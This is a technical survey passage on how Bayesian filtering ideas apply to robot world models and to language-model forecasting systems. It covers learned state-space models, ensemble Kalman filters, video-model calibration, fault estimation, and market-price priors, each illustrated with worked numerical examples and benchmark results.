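Many robot world models already contain a learned analysis step. A common design is the *recurrent state-space model*, the basis of Dreamer, a family of agents that learn to act largely by practising in their own predicted futures. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, describe the design with three learned distributions:

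$$z_t \sim f(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim E(z_t \mid o_{\le t}), \qquad o_t \sim G(o_t \mid z_t)$$

The latent dynamics $f$ give the prior, the encoder $E$ gives the posterior, and the decoder $G$ turns a latent state back into an image. Training maximises

$$\sum_t \Bigl[\log G(o_t \mid z_t) - D_{KL}\bigl(E(z_t \mid o_{\le t})\,\Vert\, f(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second subtracts the KL divergence, a measure of how far the posterior is from the prior, so it penalises predictions that need a large correction after the next observation.

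### What the learned filter lacks

The KL term also teaches the network how uncertain its predictions are. If the distributions are Gaussian and the encoder is fixed, the average divergence is smallest when

$$\sigma^2_{\text{prior}} = \sigma^2_{\text{posterior}} + \overline{(\mu_{\text{posterior}} - \mu_{\text{prior}})^2}$$

In the thermometer example, the analysis variance is 0.8. The corrections are 0.8 times innovations with a variance of 5, so their variance is $0.64 \times 5 = 3.2$. Adding the two variances gives 4, the correct background variance, without anyone having to supply $Q$. But the result depends on the encoder's variance being right, and it describes the training data. If the world later changes faster, the corrections will grow, but a frozen network may keep the old variance.

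The prior has to account for causes the robot cannot observe. Seo and Bajcsy give the example of a robot sliding a fried egg off a spatula, where the outcome depends on how much oil is on the spatula. The camera cannot detect the oil, so the prior has to cover every outcome that occurred in training. A robot in a kitchen that uses more oil would need a different prior.

Like the weather networks that do not take $R$ as an input, this network has no separate setting for observation error that an engineer could raise when a sensor degrades. This is somewhat less of a problem for cameras than for thermometers, because blur is visible in the image itself. If the training data included blurred images, the encoder may have learned to make smaller corrections when it receives one. But a camera knocked a few degrees sideways still produces sharp images, so nothing in a single image would lead the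 encoder to make a smaller correction.

When an agent plans, it has no observations of future steps, so it predicts each step from its previous prediction. Suppose the model adds an error of 0.1 per step and existing errors grow by 10%. With an observation at every step and a gain of 0.8, the error after each correction settles at about 0.03. Without observations, the error reaches 5.7 after 20 steps. The KL term compares each posterior with a prior predicted only one step past the last observation, so training does not directly penalise this build-up.

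### An ensemble filter in front of a controller

An engineer can instead keep the filter separate from the controller, as Ozan, Nóvoa and colleagues (2025), in *Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning*, did. An ensemble Kalman filter estimates the full state of the system, and a reinforcement learning controller, which learns from rewards by trial and error, chooses actions from the ensemble mean. Their test system was the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a simple model of chaotic flow on a ring:

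$$u_t = f - u\,u_x - u_{xx} - u_{xxxx}$$

Here $u$ is the velocity at position $x$ and time $t$, the subscripts mark derivatives, and $f$ is the force from eight actuators. The controller had to bring the flow to rest while using little force. The baseline was the same learning algorithm acting directly on the sensor readings.

| | Sensor readings only | With the ensemble filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | None | 10% |
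| Steps between observations | 1 | 10 |
| Fewest sensors that stabilised the flow | 8 | 3 |

With three sensors and noisier, less frequent data, the filtered controller did about as well as a baseline controller with 64 noise-free sensors. When the baseline's 64 sensors had 10% noise, its training failed.

The baseline had no memory of earlier readings and lacked the filtered controller's forecast model, so the comparison doesn't show that an ensemble filter is better than a learned one. A recurrent network might have narrowed the gap.

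That model did not have to be very accurate. One version used the true equation at a quarter of the resolution. The other was an echo state network, a recurrent network with fixed random internal connections and trained output weights. The filter updated this network's 1,000 internal variables, much as the latent-space filters for physical simulation do. The network was trained on flows with random forcing, so its unassisted forecasts became less reliable as the controller calmed the flow into states absent from the training data. Assimilation corrected the forecasts' drift without retraining. However, the initial training required complete records of the flow, which a real experiment might not provide.

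The observation error is an explicit setting in this system:

$$R = \bigl(\sigma_o \max\lvert H(x)\rvert\bigr)^2 I$$

With $\sigma_o = 0.1$ and a largest measured velocity of 3, the filter assumes a typical error of 0.3 for every sensor. An engineer who knew the sensors had become noisier could raise $\sigma_o$ without changing either network. The main tests kept the noise at 10%, so they do not show how well the controller would work with noisier sensors.

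Increasing the ensemble from 10 to 50 members improved the controller's average score by about 50%, and a further increase to 100 added only about 5%. In the most chaotic setting, Ozan and colleagues needed 200 members, more inflation and 21 actuators. They also found that the controller had to learn from rewards calculated from the estimated state, because any mismatch between the true reward and the estimated state destabilised training.

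### Do video models give the right odds?

A video generator can also serve as a world model, and an engineer could build an ensemble by generating several videos from the same starting image. The ensemble's spread would be right only if each outcome appeared as often as its true probability implies. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on scenes with known odds, including dice, playing cards, a lottery machine, a roulette wheel and a ball falling through rows of pegs. Six models each generated 32 videos of each of nine scenes, and a vision-language model recorded the outcomes. Its readings matched human readings in 94% of a sample.

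Their measure is the *total variation distance*, the share of probability that is on the wrong outcomes:

$$TV = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lvert \hat p_i - p_i \rvert$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the observed frequency of outcome $i$ and $p_i$ its true probability. Chance alone gives a fair die an average distance of about 0.16 over 32 rolls. Google's Veo 3.1 produced the same face in all 32 videos, a distance of $1 - 1/6 = 0.83$. Its videos of a person reaching a T-junction always showed the same turn. Of the 44 combinations of model and scene with enough usable videos, 28 were significantly miscalibrated. The other 16 may be miscalibrated too, because 32 videos can reveal only large errors.

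Most errors put too much probability on a few outcomes. Such an ensemble would fail in a filter. If every member shows a six and the real die shows a two, a particle filter has no matching particle to give weight to, and inflation cannot help because there are no differences between the members' outcomes to enlarge.

Generating more videos does little to correct how often a model produces each outcome. *PAWBench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven video generators with 50 videos per scene. For the 25 scenes with known odds, the distance between the generated frequencies and those odds averaged 0.31 over the models' usable scenes. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a distance, since it stayed below 0.092 in 99% of simulations with the correct odds and the same sample sizes. Doubling the number of videos revealed more of the possible outcomes but hardly changed the errors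 in their frequencies.

They also tried to correct the odds by fine-tuning one generator on videos of falling pencils. An upright pencil should fall left half the time, and a pencil that already leans left should always fall left. Training on 80% left falls gave the correct result for the leaning pencil, but the upright one then fell left almost every time. Training on 20% left falls brought the upright pencil closest to even odds, but the leaning one then fell left only half the time. The training changed the overall frequency of left falls, but the model didn't learn how the odds depend on the pencil's state, and a filter needs a forecast model that captures this dependence.

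Scenes with dice and pencils differ greatly from most robot tasks, and Sadeghi and colleagues leave open whether good calibration on such scenes predicts good calibration on ordinary footage.

### Confidence in each part of a video

A separate network can estimate where a generated video is likely to be wrong. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced one called C3, which estimates the probability that the error in each small patch of the latent video is below a chosen threshold. They trained it with *proper scoring rules*, such as the Brier score, which give the lowest expected penalty to a forecast of the true probability. If a patch's error is below the threshold 70% of the time, a forecast of 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, while an overconfident forecast of 90% has 0.25.

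On DROID, a large set of robot recordings, C3's calibration error was 0.073. Mei and colleagues also recorded 50 runs on a real robot arm with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or gripper attachments. The calibration error rose only to 0.10, although the videos became much worse. The researchers caution that the theoretical guarantee covers only the training distribution, so this result may not carry over to other changes.

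C3's confidence only weakly indicated which patches were wrong, with a correlation of −0.15 with the actual error on DROID. C3 was much better at calibration than at distinguishing accurate patches from inaccurate ones. In another comparison, its confidence had a correlation of −0.36 with the error, while the variance among several generated videos had a correlation of 0.42. Generating several videos was therefore slightly more informative, but it took much more computation.

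A filter could use C3's probabilities at several thresholds to estimate how large the error in each patch is likely to be. But those probabilities do not show how errors in different patches vary together. Without those covariances, a clear view of a robot's hand could not correct the estimate of an object hidden behind it.

### Updating the model during a task

The methods so far leave the world model unchanged while the robot works. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *AdaJEPA*, update it after every action. Their world model predicts the latent encoding of the next image and never reconstructs the image itself. A planner searches for actions whose predicted result is close to a goal image, carries out the first few, and plans again from the new image. AdaJEPA adds one gradient step before each new plan, which adjusts the last layers of the encoder and the predictor to reduce the error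 on the five most recent transitions:

$$\Omega \leftarrow \Omega - \eta\,\nabla_\Omega\,\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i}\lVert f(z_i, a_i) - z_{i+1}\rVert^2$$

Here $\Omega$ stands for the adjusted weights and $\eta$ for the step size. Each new task starts again from the original weights.

In a simulated task of pushing a block to a target position, the update nearly doubled the success rate on block shapes absent from training. It also helped with blurred, noisy and dark images. The gains were modest when the block or its target marker changed colour, probably because the model used colour to tell the two apart.

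The step size $\eta$ plays a role similar to the Kalman gain, but it doesn't change with the uncertainty in the weights. The update also doesn't distinguish a wrong model from a bad observation. A slippery table and a dirty lens both raise the prediction error, and in either case the gradient step changes both the encoder and the predictor.

### Estimating a fault with the model frozen

If an engineer knows what kind of fault to expect, the robot can estimate the fault directly without changing the model. *ACTUS How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for faults that change the effect of commands, such as a slipped joint that rotates every movement or a weak motor that shortens it. It describes such a fault with numbers $\delta$, four for movements in a plane and six for movements in space. Estimating $\delta$ is close to state augmentation, with the fault as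 the extra parameter.

For each action, the frozen model predicts the next latent state, and the difference from the actual encoding is the innovation $r_t$. The model can also predict how each possible fault would change the next latent state. These sensitivities form the matrix $J_t$, so that $r_t \approx J_t\delta + \varepsilon_t$, where $\varepsilon_t$ is the model's ordinary error. Its covariance $\Sigma_t$ comes from runs without a fault. The method, called ACTUS, then adds up

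$$S = \sum_t J_t^T\Sigma_t^{-1}r_t, \qquad F = \sum_t J_t^T\Sigma_t^{-1}J_t$$

and computes

$$\hat\delta = F^{-1}S, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(\hat\delta) \approx \kappa F^{-1}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{S^TF^{-1}S}{\kappa}$$

The factor $\kappa$ allows for errors that vary more than expected. An alarm goes off when $\Lambda$ exceeds a threshold set for a chosen false-alarm rate, such as 5%. The planner then adjusts its commands to cancel the estimated fault. For larger faults, ACTUS recalculates the sensitivities at each new estimate and repeats the step.

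Suppose there is one possible fault and the latent state has two coordinates. A fault of size 1 would move the first coordinate by 2 and not change the second, and the model's ordinary errors have a variance of 1 in each coordinate. If the first coordinate is off by 0.4 on average over 25 actions, then $S = 20$ and $F = 100$. With $\kappa = 1$, the estimated fault is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1, and $\Lambda$ is 4, just above the 5% threshold of 3.84. In a monitor that only adds up squared innovations, the expected total would rise from 50 to 54, which is easy to miss because the total normally varies by about 10.

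Innovations can even shrink when a fault appears. A weak motor moves the robot less, and small movements are easier to predict. Li and colleagues found that the total squared innovation was nearly useless for detecting the weakest faults.

They then compared ACTUS with methods that adapt the model during the task. All of them used the same world model, planner and faults, and the table shows how often the robot completed the task:

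| | Pushing a block | Moving a cube |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 87.3% | 52.0% |
| Fault, frozen model | 65.0% | 37.8% |
| AdaJEPA | 62.7% | 34.7% |
| JEPA-TTT, which also updates the predictor | 67.3% | 39.1% |
| ACTUS | 86.2% | 43.2% |
| Planner told the true fault after the first block of actions | 86.4% | 44.0% |

ACTUS recovered almost all of the lost success in the first task but only about 40% in the second. A planner that knew the true fault did barely better, so errors in ACTUS's estimates were not the main limit. Some of the loss occurred before compensation began, and some corrections were impossible. For example, a motor at half strength would need a command of 1.6 to produce a movement of 0.8, but the largest command allowed is 1.

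The comparison favours ACTUS in two ways. First, every fault was of the kind ACTUS assumes, which can be represented as a change of commands. AdaJEPA can also adjust to other changes, such as a new block shape. Second, ACTUS pooled data from 50 runs with the same fault, so it could often estimate the fault after a single block of actions. One robot working alone obtained 86% of the possible gain within sixteen runs. Adding a version of AdaJEPA to ACTUS raised success in the first task to 87.7%.

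Knowing the form of the fault still made a large difference. AdaJEPA adjusted 2.6 million weights, and ACTUS estimated four numbers in the first task. An intermediate method fitted a general linear correction with 110 numbers to the commands and reached 77.8%.

When Li and colleagues let ACTUS compensate from the start instead of waiting for an alarm, success in the cube task without a fault fell by 7.5 percentage points, because the filter compensated for a fault that did not exist. When the fault changed over time, with one motor gradually losing strength, a Kalman filter that allowed the fault to drift recovered 26.6 percentage points of success, compared with 12 for an estimate that weighted all past data equally.

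On a real arm, the team shifted the base joint by 10 degrees without changing the joint sensors' readings. ACTUS estimated the shift at 10.1 degrees from the wrist camera. Compensating for it cut the typical error at the end of a reach from 36–38 mm to 3.0–5.5 mm, about as much as the arm varies between identical reaches. The estimates needed fault-free runs from the same session as a reference, because the model's error changed between sessions. Without that reference, more runs would not reveal a fault smaller than this change, because all the runs in a session would share the model's error.

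### Better predictions with the same success rate

A more accurate world model does not always make a robot more successful. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same World, Different Knowledge*, flew a simulated quadrotor through 100 scenes with four different prediction models. The planner and the obstacle detector stayed the same:

| Prediction model | Position error after one second | Successful flights | Median flight time |
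|---|---|---|---|
| Simple equations of motion | 32.8 cm | 68 | 4.25 s |
| The same equations with a learned correction | 8.2 cm | 69 | 2.75 s |
| Fully learned | 6.3 cm | 69 | 3.00 s |
| Detailed equations with the true parameters | 2.6 cm | 69 | 3.20 s |

The errors differ by a factor of more than 12, but the success rates are practically the same. Much of the difficulty came from detecting obstacles. When Min and colleagues replaced the obstacle detector with true distances, crashes with the second model fell from 21 to 4. Many of those flights then ran out of time, so successes rose only to 73. Better prediction still helped somewhat, since flights with the least accurate model were the slowest.

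Wrong information about the vehicle mattered much more. The planner needs the quadrotor's mass and thrust, which a real operator would have to estimate. With the mass 10% too high and the thrust 10% too low, the second model's successes fell from 69 to 8. With the errors reversed, they fell only to 17, although the typical prediction error was larger (74.7 cm compared with 61.0 cm), so ranking the two cases by prediction error would put them in the wrong order. Training with randomly altered values of mass and thrust restored success to 65%.

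The same remedy did harm when Min and colleagues applied it to a network that estimates the wind from the vehicle's motion. In strong wind, the success rates were:

| Where the wrong mass and thrust values went | Original wind estimator | Estimator trained on altered values |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 67% | 57% |
| Wind estimator only | 49% | 56% |
| Wind estimator and prediction model | 67% | 56% |

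The original estimator did well in the last case because two errors cancelled. Suppose that, ignoring gravity, the thrust accelerates the vehicle by 10 metres per second squared and the wind adds 1. With the wrong values, the estimator attributes 8.2 to the thrust and the remaining 2.8 to the wind. A prediction model with the same wrong values adds 8.2 and 2.8 and gets the correct total of 11. A model with the right values would add 10 to the estimator's 2.8 and get 12.8. When the thrust changes, the errors cancel only partly. At half thrust, the true total is 6, and the model with the wrong values predicts 6.9.

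An engineer who tested the wind estimator alone would have chosen the version that did worse in the complete system. This reversal was clear only when the assumed mass was too high and the assumed thrust too low. When the errors were in the opposite direction and both parts shared them, the original estimator still did better, by 60 flights to 52, but the difference could have been due to chance.

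## Can a language model that forecasts events be run as a filter?

A filter for a yes-or-no event has to track only one number, the probability $p$. Bayes' rule is simplest in *log-odds*, $\operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If $s$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, a new report $y_t$ changes the log-odds by

$$\operatorname{logit} p_t = \operatorname{logit} p_{t-1} + \lambda_t, \qquad \lambda_t = \log\frac{p(y_t \mid s=1,\, y_{1:t-1})}{p(y_t \mid s=0,\, y_{1:t-1})}$$

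where $y_{1:t-1}$ are the earlier reports. The previous probability is the background, and $\lambda_t$ measures how much more likely the report is if the event is going to happen.

Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 40% chance of passing, and a newspaper reports that a party leader supports it. If that report is three times as likely when the bill is going to pass as when it is going to fail, the odds rise from 0.67 to 2 and the probability to 67%. A second newspaper then quotes the same speech. Given the first report, the second is about equally likely whether the bill is going to pass or fail, so it should barely change the forecast. A forecaster that treated the two reports as independent evidence would triple the odds again and reach 86%.

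The filter also needs a rule for what happens between reports. If the unknown is whether the bill has a majority today, the answer can change from week to week. With an 80% chance of a majority now and a 10% chance per week of a switch in either direction, next week's background is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$. If the unknown is the final outcome, it doesn't change, but a lack of news is evidence about it. For example, a minister might have a 30% chance of resigning within three months, with the same chance of resigning in each month he or she is still in office. After two months without a resignation, the chance of one by the end of the third month is only 11%, but a forecaster that updates only when news arrives would still put it at 30%.

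A language model has to supply both the likelihoods and this rule of change from what it learned in training.

### Letting the language model make the update

Murphy's Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, the system with the written belief state, appeared in April 2026. At each step, the language model revises that belief and chooses an action, such as searching the web or looking at a data series. For questions from a prediction market, the prompt also contains the market price. The final forecast averages five independent runs.

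Murphy tested it on 400 question-date pairs from ForecastBench, a public benchmark. Half the questions came from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The other half asked whether a quantity such as a share price would rise. All the forecast dates were in the past, so Murphy filtered the search results by date, but an audit still found information from after the forecast date in 1.5% of them.

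With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system scored 73.3 on the Brier Index. A baseline that used market prices and historical frequencies, without a language model, scored 69.9. Most of the reliable gain came from the data questions. On market questions, the system scored 2.3 points better than the market price, but this difference could be due to chance.

To isolate the effect of the belief state, Murphy ran the same search loop without it:

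| Language model | Score without belief state | Change with belief state | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.16 | +3.00 | 1.95 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.26 | +1.99 | 1.12 to 3.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.18 | −0.42 | −0.86 to 0.002 |

The two Gemini models gained mainly on market questions. On these, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9 without a belief state and 84.2 with one, while repeating the market price would have scored 81.5. Its five runs also agreed more closely with a belief state, with a typical standard deviation of 0.03 instead of 0.09. The belief state may have kept individual runs from moving far from a good starting estimate. GPT-5.4's runs did not become more consistent, and Murphy does not know why that model didn't benefit.

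A Kalman filter can discard old observations because its mean and covariance hold everything it needs from them. Murphy tested whether a written belief can replace the history in the same way. One version kept all its past searches and beliefs, and the other was given only the question, its latest belief and the latest result. On 100 new questions, the version without the history scored 75.12 and the version with it scored 72.72. The 95% interval for the difference in favor of discarding the history runs from −0.17 to 4.36, so discarding it probably did little or no harm. The comparison covers only the 92 questions on which both versions completed all their runs.

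The model's updates can look very unlike a filter's. One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the probability fell from 50% to 5% after a first search, then jumped to 65% when the model found the executive order that renamed the gulf and learned that Google Maps had changed its label. That jump corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 35 in favour. The probability stayed at 65% for seven more steps, then dropped to 28% at submission with no new search result. The model had only then combined two things it had already found, that the page looked old and that the site's maps were fixed images that someone had to edit by hand.

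The late drop in probability improved the forecast, since the site did not change the name in time, and the other four runs did not take the point about the maps into account. But a Bayesian filter uses all the information in an observation when it arrives. Here the same evidence had no effect for a while and then counted about 5 to 1 against the name change, so the probability at any one step did not reliably reflect the evidence so far.

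### Updating with explicit likelihoods

Murphy also tried the orthodox method, in which the language model supplies only the likelihoods and Bayes' rule does the rest. For each search result, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the text would be if the event were going to happen, and in a separate call how typical it would be if not. With ratings $r_t(1)$ and $r_t(0)$, the update is

$$\operatorname{logit} p_T = \operatorname{logit} p_0 + a\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lambda_t, \qquad \lambda_t = \log\frac{r_t(1)+0.5}{r_t(0)+0.5}$$

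Ratings of 8 and 5 give a likelihood ratio of $8.5/5.5 = 1.5$, and the most extreme ratings give 21. Asking the model directly for the ratio worked worse, because its answers were too large and often on the wrong side of 1. The exponent $a$ is the *tempering* coefficient, and values below 1 make every report count for less.

Murphy replayed the same search results through each method on 80 questions. The prior was the market price, or 50% where there was none.

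| Method | Best $a$ | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | – | 63.08 |
| Ratings of the raw text | 0.05 | 63.11 |
| The same, taking all earlier text into account | 0 | 63.08 |
| The same, taking the written belief into account instead | 0.35 | 64.93 |
| Ratings of short summaries, with the written belief and earlier summaries | 0.35 | 65.73 |
| The language model's own update | – | 70.38 |

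The best explicit method improved on the prior by only about a third as much as the language model's own update did. Even that figure is optimistic, because Murphy chose each $a$ to give the best score on these same 80 questions. In one row the best $a$ was zero, which means ignoring the evidence.

This failure comes from the likelihoods, not from Bayes' rule. A text can be very typical of both a world where the bill passes and one where it fails. If it is equally typical of both, small errors in the two ratings determine whether the update raises or lowers the probability of passage. When the language model makes the update itself, it can reason about what a report implies for the question without estimating how probable the text was.

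### What tempering does to the error variances

For Gaussian beliefs, tempering turns out to be the same thing as two familiar adjustments to a filter. Raising a Gaussian likelihood to the power $a$ gives

$$\left[\exp\left(-\frac{(y-x)^2}{2R}\right)\right]^a = \exp\left(-\frac{(y-x)^2}{2\,(R/a)}\right)$$

which is the likelihood of an observation with error variance $R/a$. Raising the prior to a power $g$ works the same way:

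$$\left[\exp\left(-\frac{(x-x^b)^2}{2P^b}\right)\right]^g = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x^b)^2}{2\,(P^b/g)}\right)$$

Tempering the likelihood by $a$ therefore divides the observation error variance by $a$, and tempering the prior by $g$ multiplies the background variance by $1/g$, which is multiplicative inflation. With both in place, the gain is

$$K = \frac{P^b/g}{P^b/g + R/a}$$

In the thermometer example, $a = 0.35$ raises the observation error variance from 1 to 2.86, which lowers the gain from 0.8 to 0.58 and the analysis from 22.4°C to 21.75°C. A prior exponent of $g = 0.8$ is equivalent to the inflation factor of 1.25 that kept the earlier filter's gain at 0.2. Setting both exponents to 0.5 leaves the estimate at 22.4°C but doubles its reported variance.

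The first link suggests how to treat overlapping reports. The earlier remedy for $n$ reports with an error correlation of $c$ was to make each error variance $1+(n-1)c$ times larger, so the matching exponent is

$$a = \frac{1}{1+(n-1)c}$$

For ten reports with a correlation of 0.5, the exponent is 0.18. An exponent of 0.35 would fit ten reports with a correlation of about 0.2, which is plausible for news coverage of one event.

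However, overlap cannot explain all of Murphy's results. Even ten exact copies of one report would only require $a = 0.1$, and no run had more than ten steps, so an exponent of 0.05 or 0 means that the ratings themselves carried little information. The methods that took earlier evidence into account also did best at 0.35 or below, although they should have needed no tempering, because a correct likelihood ratio already accounts for the earlier reports.

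A single exponent also treats every source alike, as if a weather centre used one error variance for all its instruments. If nine of ten articles reprint an agency story and the tenth quotes a court ruling, the nine should together count as one report and the ruling in full. This requires tracing each article to its original source, which a language model can probably do more reliably than it can rate likelihoods.

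### Do language models forget old evidence?

The second link is a way to describe how much weight a language model gives old data. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) compared language models with a filter that raises its previous belief to a power $g$ before each update. The filter weights all observations equally when $g = 1$, but when $g$ is below 1, an observation's weight shrinks by a factor of $g$ at every later step.

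The researchers used two tasks of 100 observations each. In one, a loaded die favoured one face for the first 50 rolls and a different face from roll 51. In the other, numbers were drawn from a bell curve whose mean jumped from 2 to −2 at the same point. At each step, the researchers gave the language model all the past outcomes and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the next one. They then looked for the value of $g$ that brought the filter's predictions closest to the model's.

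The size of $g$ matters a great deal after the die changes. Ten rolls later, a filter with perfect memory gives the new rolls only 10/60, or 17%, of the weight, while one with $g = 0.9$ gives them 65%. Faster adaptation also makes the estimate noisier. If the die never changed, the estimate from the filter with $g = 0.9$ would never become more accurate than a plain average of about 19 rolls.

For every model, the best-fitting $g$ was significantly below 1, and models trained to follow instructions forgot faster than their base versions. The models also followed their best-fitting filters fairly closely. The mismatch was typically under 13% of the total error in the analysis, and the rest was the difference between the fitted filter and the true odds.

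Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models discount old evidence in a principled way. But both tasks contained a change, and an ideal observer who knew that changes were possible would discount old rolls too, so the experiment can't distinguish a fixed tendency to forget from a response to the surprising new data. The models were also small and old by 2026 standards (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Mistral with 7 billion and Gemma 2 with 2 billion), and a list of die rolls is much simpler than a news archive.

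Forgetting by tempering would also be a bad rule for rare events. It multiplies the log-odds by $g$, which pulls every probability towards 50%. An event with a 2% chance would rise to 20% after ten steps with $g = 0.9$, although nothing had happened. A rule that moves the probability back towards the event's usual frequency would avoid this.

### The market price as a background

Language models make weak priors on their own. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, asked six models about resolved Polymarket questions without letting them search or see the market price. On questions that resolved after mid-2025, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. Answering every question with the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.216.

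A prediction market's price is a much better background because it already combines what many traders know. The language model's forecast then acts as an observation. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, tried this on 856 markets on the Kalshi exchange, each about whether a company would use a particular word in its next earnings call. The language model, GPT-5.1, read recent news and the transcript of the previous call.

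| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Language model without the price | 0.1991 |
| Language model with the price as one more fact | 0.1674 |
| Language model told to treat the price as a prior and update it | 0.1470 |
| Market price alone | 0.1402 |
| 70% market price, 30% updated forecast | 0.1392 |

Even when instructed to start from the price, the language model produced forecasts that were less accurate on average than the price itself. It moved too far from the price in response to the text, so the mixture moved only 30% of the way from the price to the model's answer, which amounts to a fixed gain of 0.3. The mixture improved on the price by less than 1%.

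The language model helped most when the market price implied an uncertain outcome. In 70 cases, the model's forecast and the market price fell on opposite sides of 50%. The model's forecast was better in 22 of the 38 cases where the price was between 50% and 70%, but in only 6 of the other 32. These numbers are small, but a gain that depends on the price might do better than a fixed one.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, worked out the best gain in general. Let $q$ be the market price, $f$ the language model's forecast and $y$ the outcome. With $d = f - q$ for the disagreement and $e = q - y$ for the market's error, the forecast $q + k\,d$ has the lowest Brier score when

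$$k = -\frac{\overline{d\,e}}{\overline{d^2}}, \qquad \text{which improves on the price by}\quad \frac{(\overline{d\,e})^2}{\overline{d^2}}$$

If the two forecasters' errors were independent and averaged zero, this $k$ would equal the Kalman gain. In practice they share most of their error, because an unexpected outcome makes both forecasts wrong.

Suppose the forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, so that $\overline{d^2} = 0.04$, and $\overline{d\,e} = -0.01$. The language model's Brier score is then 0.02 worse than the market's, but moving the market's forecasts a quarter of the way towards the model's lowers the market's score by 0.0025. A forecast can therefore be a useful observation even if it scores worse than the market, as long as it tends to differ from the market in the right direction.

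The measured results were close to this example. On 4,974 questions from markets, forecasting crowds and statistical models, the best of four language models had a Brier score of 0.0946, 25% worse than the existing forecasts' 0.0757. Combining all four models' forecasts with the existing ones, using weights learned from earlier questions, lowered the score to 0.0732, an improvement of 3.35%. The models had no search tools, so a system that reads the news might improve the score more.

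The gain depended on how much information the existing forecast already contained. It was close to zero on Polymarket and about ten times larger on Manifold, where people bet play money. The total weight on the language models fell from 0.20 in the quarter of markets and crowds with the fewest participants to 0.03 in the quarter with the most. If thousands of traders have already read a report, the price reflects it, and adding the report again would count the same evidence twice.

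Combining the language model's forecast with the price helped only about half as much when the model had been shown the price, because its forecast then contained part of the background and was no longer a separate observation. Kim and colleagues' language model needed the price to forecast well by itself, but a system that combines the forecasts afterwards gains more from a model that hasn't seen the price.

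Tiwari and colleagues made all these forecasts after the events, so the models' training data may have included some of the answers. On a separate set of 1,173 later questions, the gain was similar in size, but its uncertainty interval included zero.

### How current forecasters compare with the price

On ForecastBench, the best AI systems now match *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, ranked a system from Cassi AI first and reported that it and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with the superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first named entry to rank above them on market questions.

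The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with forecasts on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to measuring improving systems against a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

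Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus, a forecasting platform, beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

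For a filter, it is more useful to compare the forecast with the background, which here is the market price. ForecastBench includes a recent price with each market question, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates what a forecaster would score by copying it. In August 2026, copying would have scored 70.9, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. The benchmark adjusts these scores for difficulty, so they do not match Murphy's figures.

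Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did reliably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters did beat the price when tested individually, and Dominus considers those tests fair because others had singled out both beforehand. Many of the 527 are old or simple models, so the total is weak evidence about the best current systems. Still, most entries made a good background worse, as GPT-5.1 did on Kalshi.

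### Replaying events in order

A ForecastBench market question takes a single forecast, so a high score does not show that a system can update a belief over time. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tests this by replaying the news from 24 December 2025 to 28 March 2026 one day at a time. An agent can search everything published up to the simulated date, revise any of 330 forecasts, and learn the answers as questions resolve.

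The questions have open-ended answers, such as a name, and the agent spreads its probability over up to five of them. The score for a question is

$$1 - \sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2$$

where the sum covers the agent's answers and the correct one, and $o_i$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Giving no forecast scores 0. Putting 70% on a wrong answer and nothing on the right one scores $1 - (0.49 + 1) = -0.49$.

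The best agent, GPT-5.5, ranked the right answer first in its final forecast on about 25% of questions. Several agents scored below zero, which is worse than making no forecast. In early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen agents hardly behaved like filters. They made their forecasts on the first day and then only moved the date forward, until the researchers added prompts that encouraged them to update.

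Goel and colleagues then tested how well GPT-5.5 used the incoming news:

| How GPT-5.5 made its forecasts | Correct first choice |
|---|---|
| Day by day, with no new articles after the start | 17.9% |
| Day by day, with new articles | 24.8% |
| Afresh, one day before each question resolved | 31.2% |

A well-tuned filter should do at least as well as an analysis made from scratch, because it has the same observations plus a background. Here the running forecasts captured only about half of the improvement that the news made possible. Part of the difference may be because the running agent had to decide every day which of hundreds of questions to revisit, while the fresh forecasts came from a separate prompt for each question.

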